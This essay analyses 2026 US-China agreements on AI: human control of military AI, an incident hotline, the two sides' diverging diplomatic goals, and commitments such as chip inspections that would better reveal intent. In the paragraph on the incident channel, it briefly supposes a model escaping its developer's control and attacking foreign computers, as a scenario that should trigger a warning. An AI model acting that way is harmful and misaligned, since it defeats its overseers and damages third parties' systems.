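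*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. Because the word "major" is vague, a commander could approve an attack once, leave hundreds of drones to choose their own targets, and still claim that a person was involved.

The incident channel has a similar gap. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea was more precise. It required ships to keep clear of each other and banned simulated attacks, and officials met every year to review how it was working. An AI equivalent might require a warning within hours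 if a model escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers.

The two governments also want different things from diplomacy. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that hours before the September talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the visit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI rules. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports the same contrast in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

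Neither side promised to limit what its AI can do, and none of the official accounts mentions AGI. A country could agree to all of this whether it was racing to AGI or only wanted better factories. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. Xi's remark in September that the two countries should not "guard against each other" is more revealing, since it fits Beijing's long-standing complaint about export controls. Washington tightened those controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation there. Chip controls and safety talks can evidently coexist, at least while neither side has to commit to much in the talks.

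A promise that requires a country to give something up would be better evidence of its goals. If Beijing agreed to let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres, or to stop training models above a certain size when Washington did the same, it would give up part of its ability to pivot to racing. The same offer from Washington would require American companies to give up part of their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
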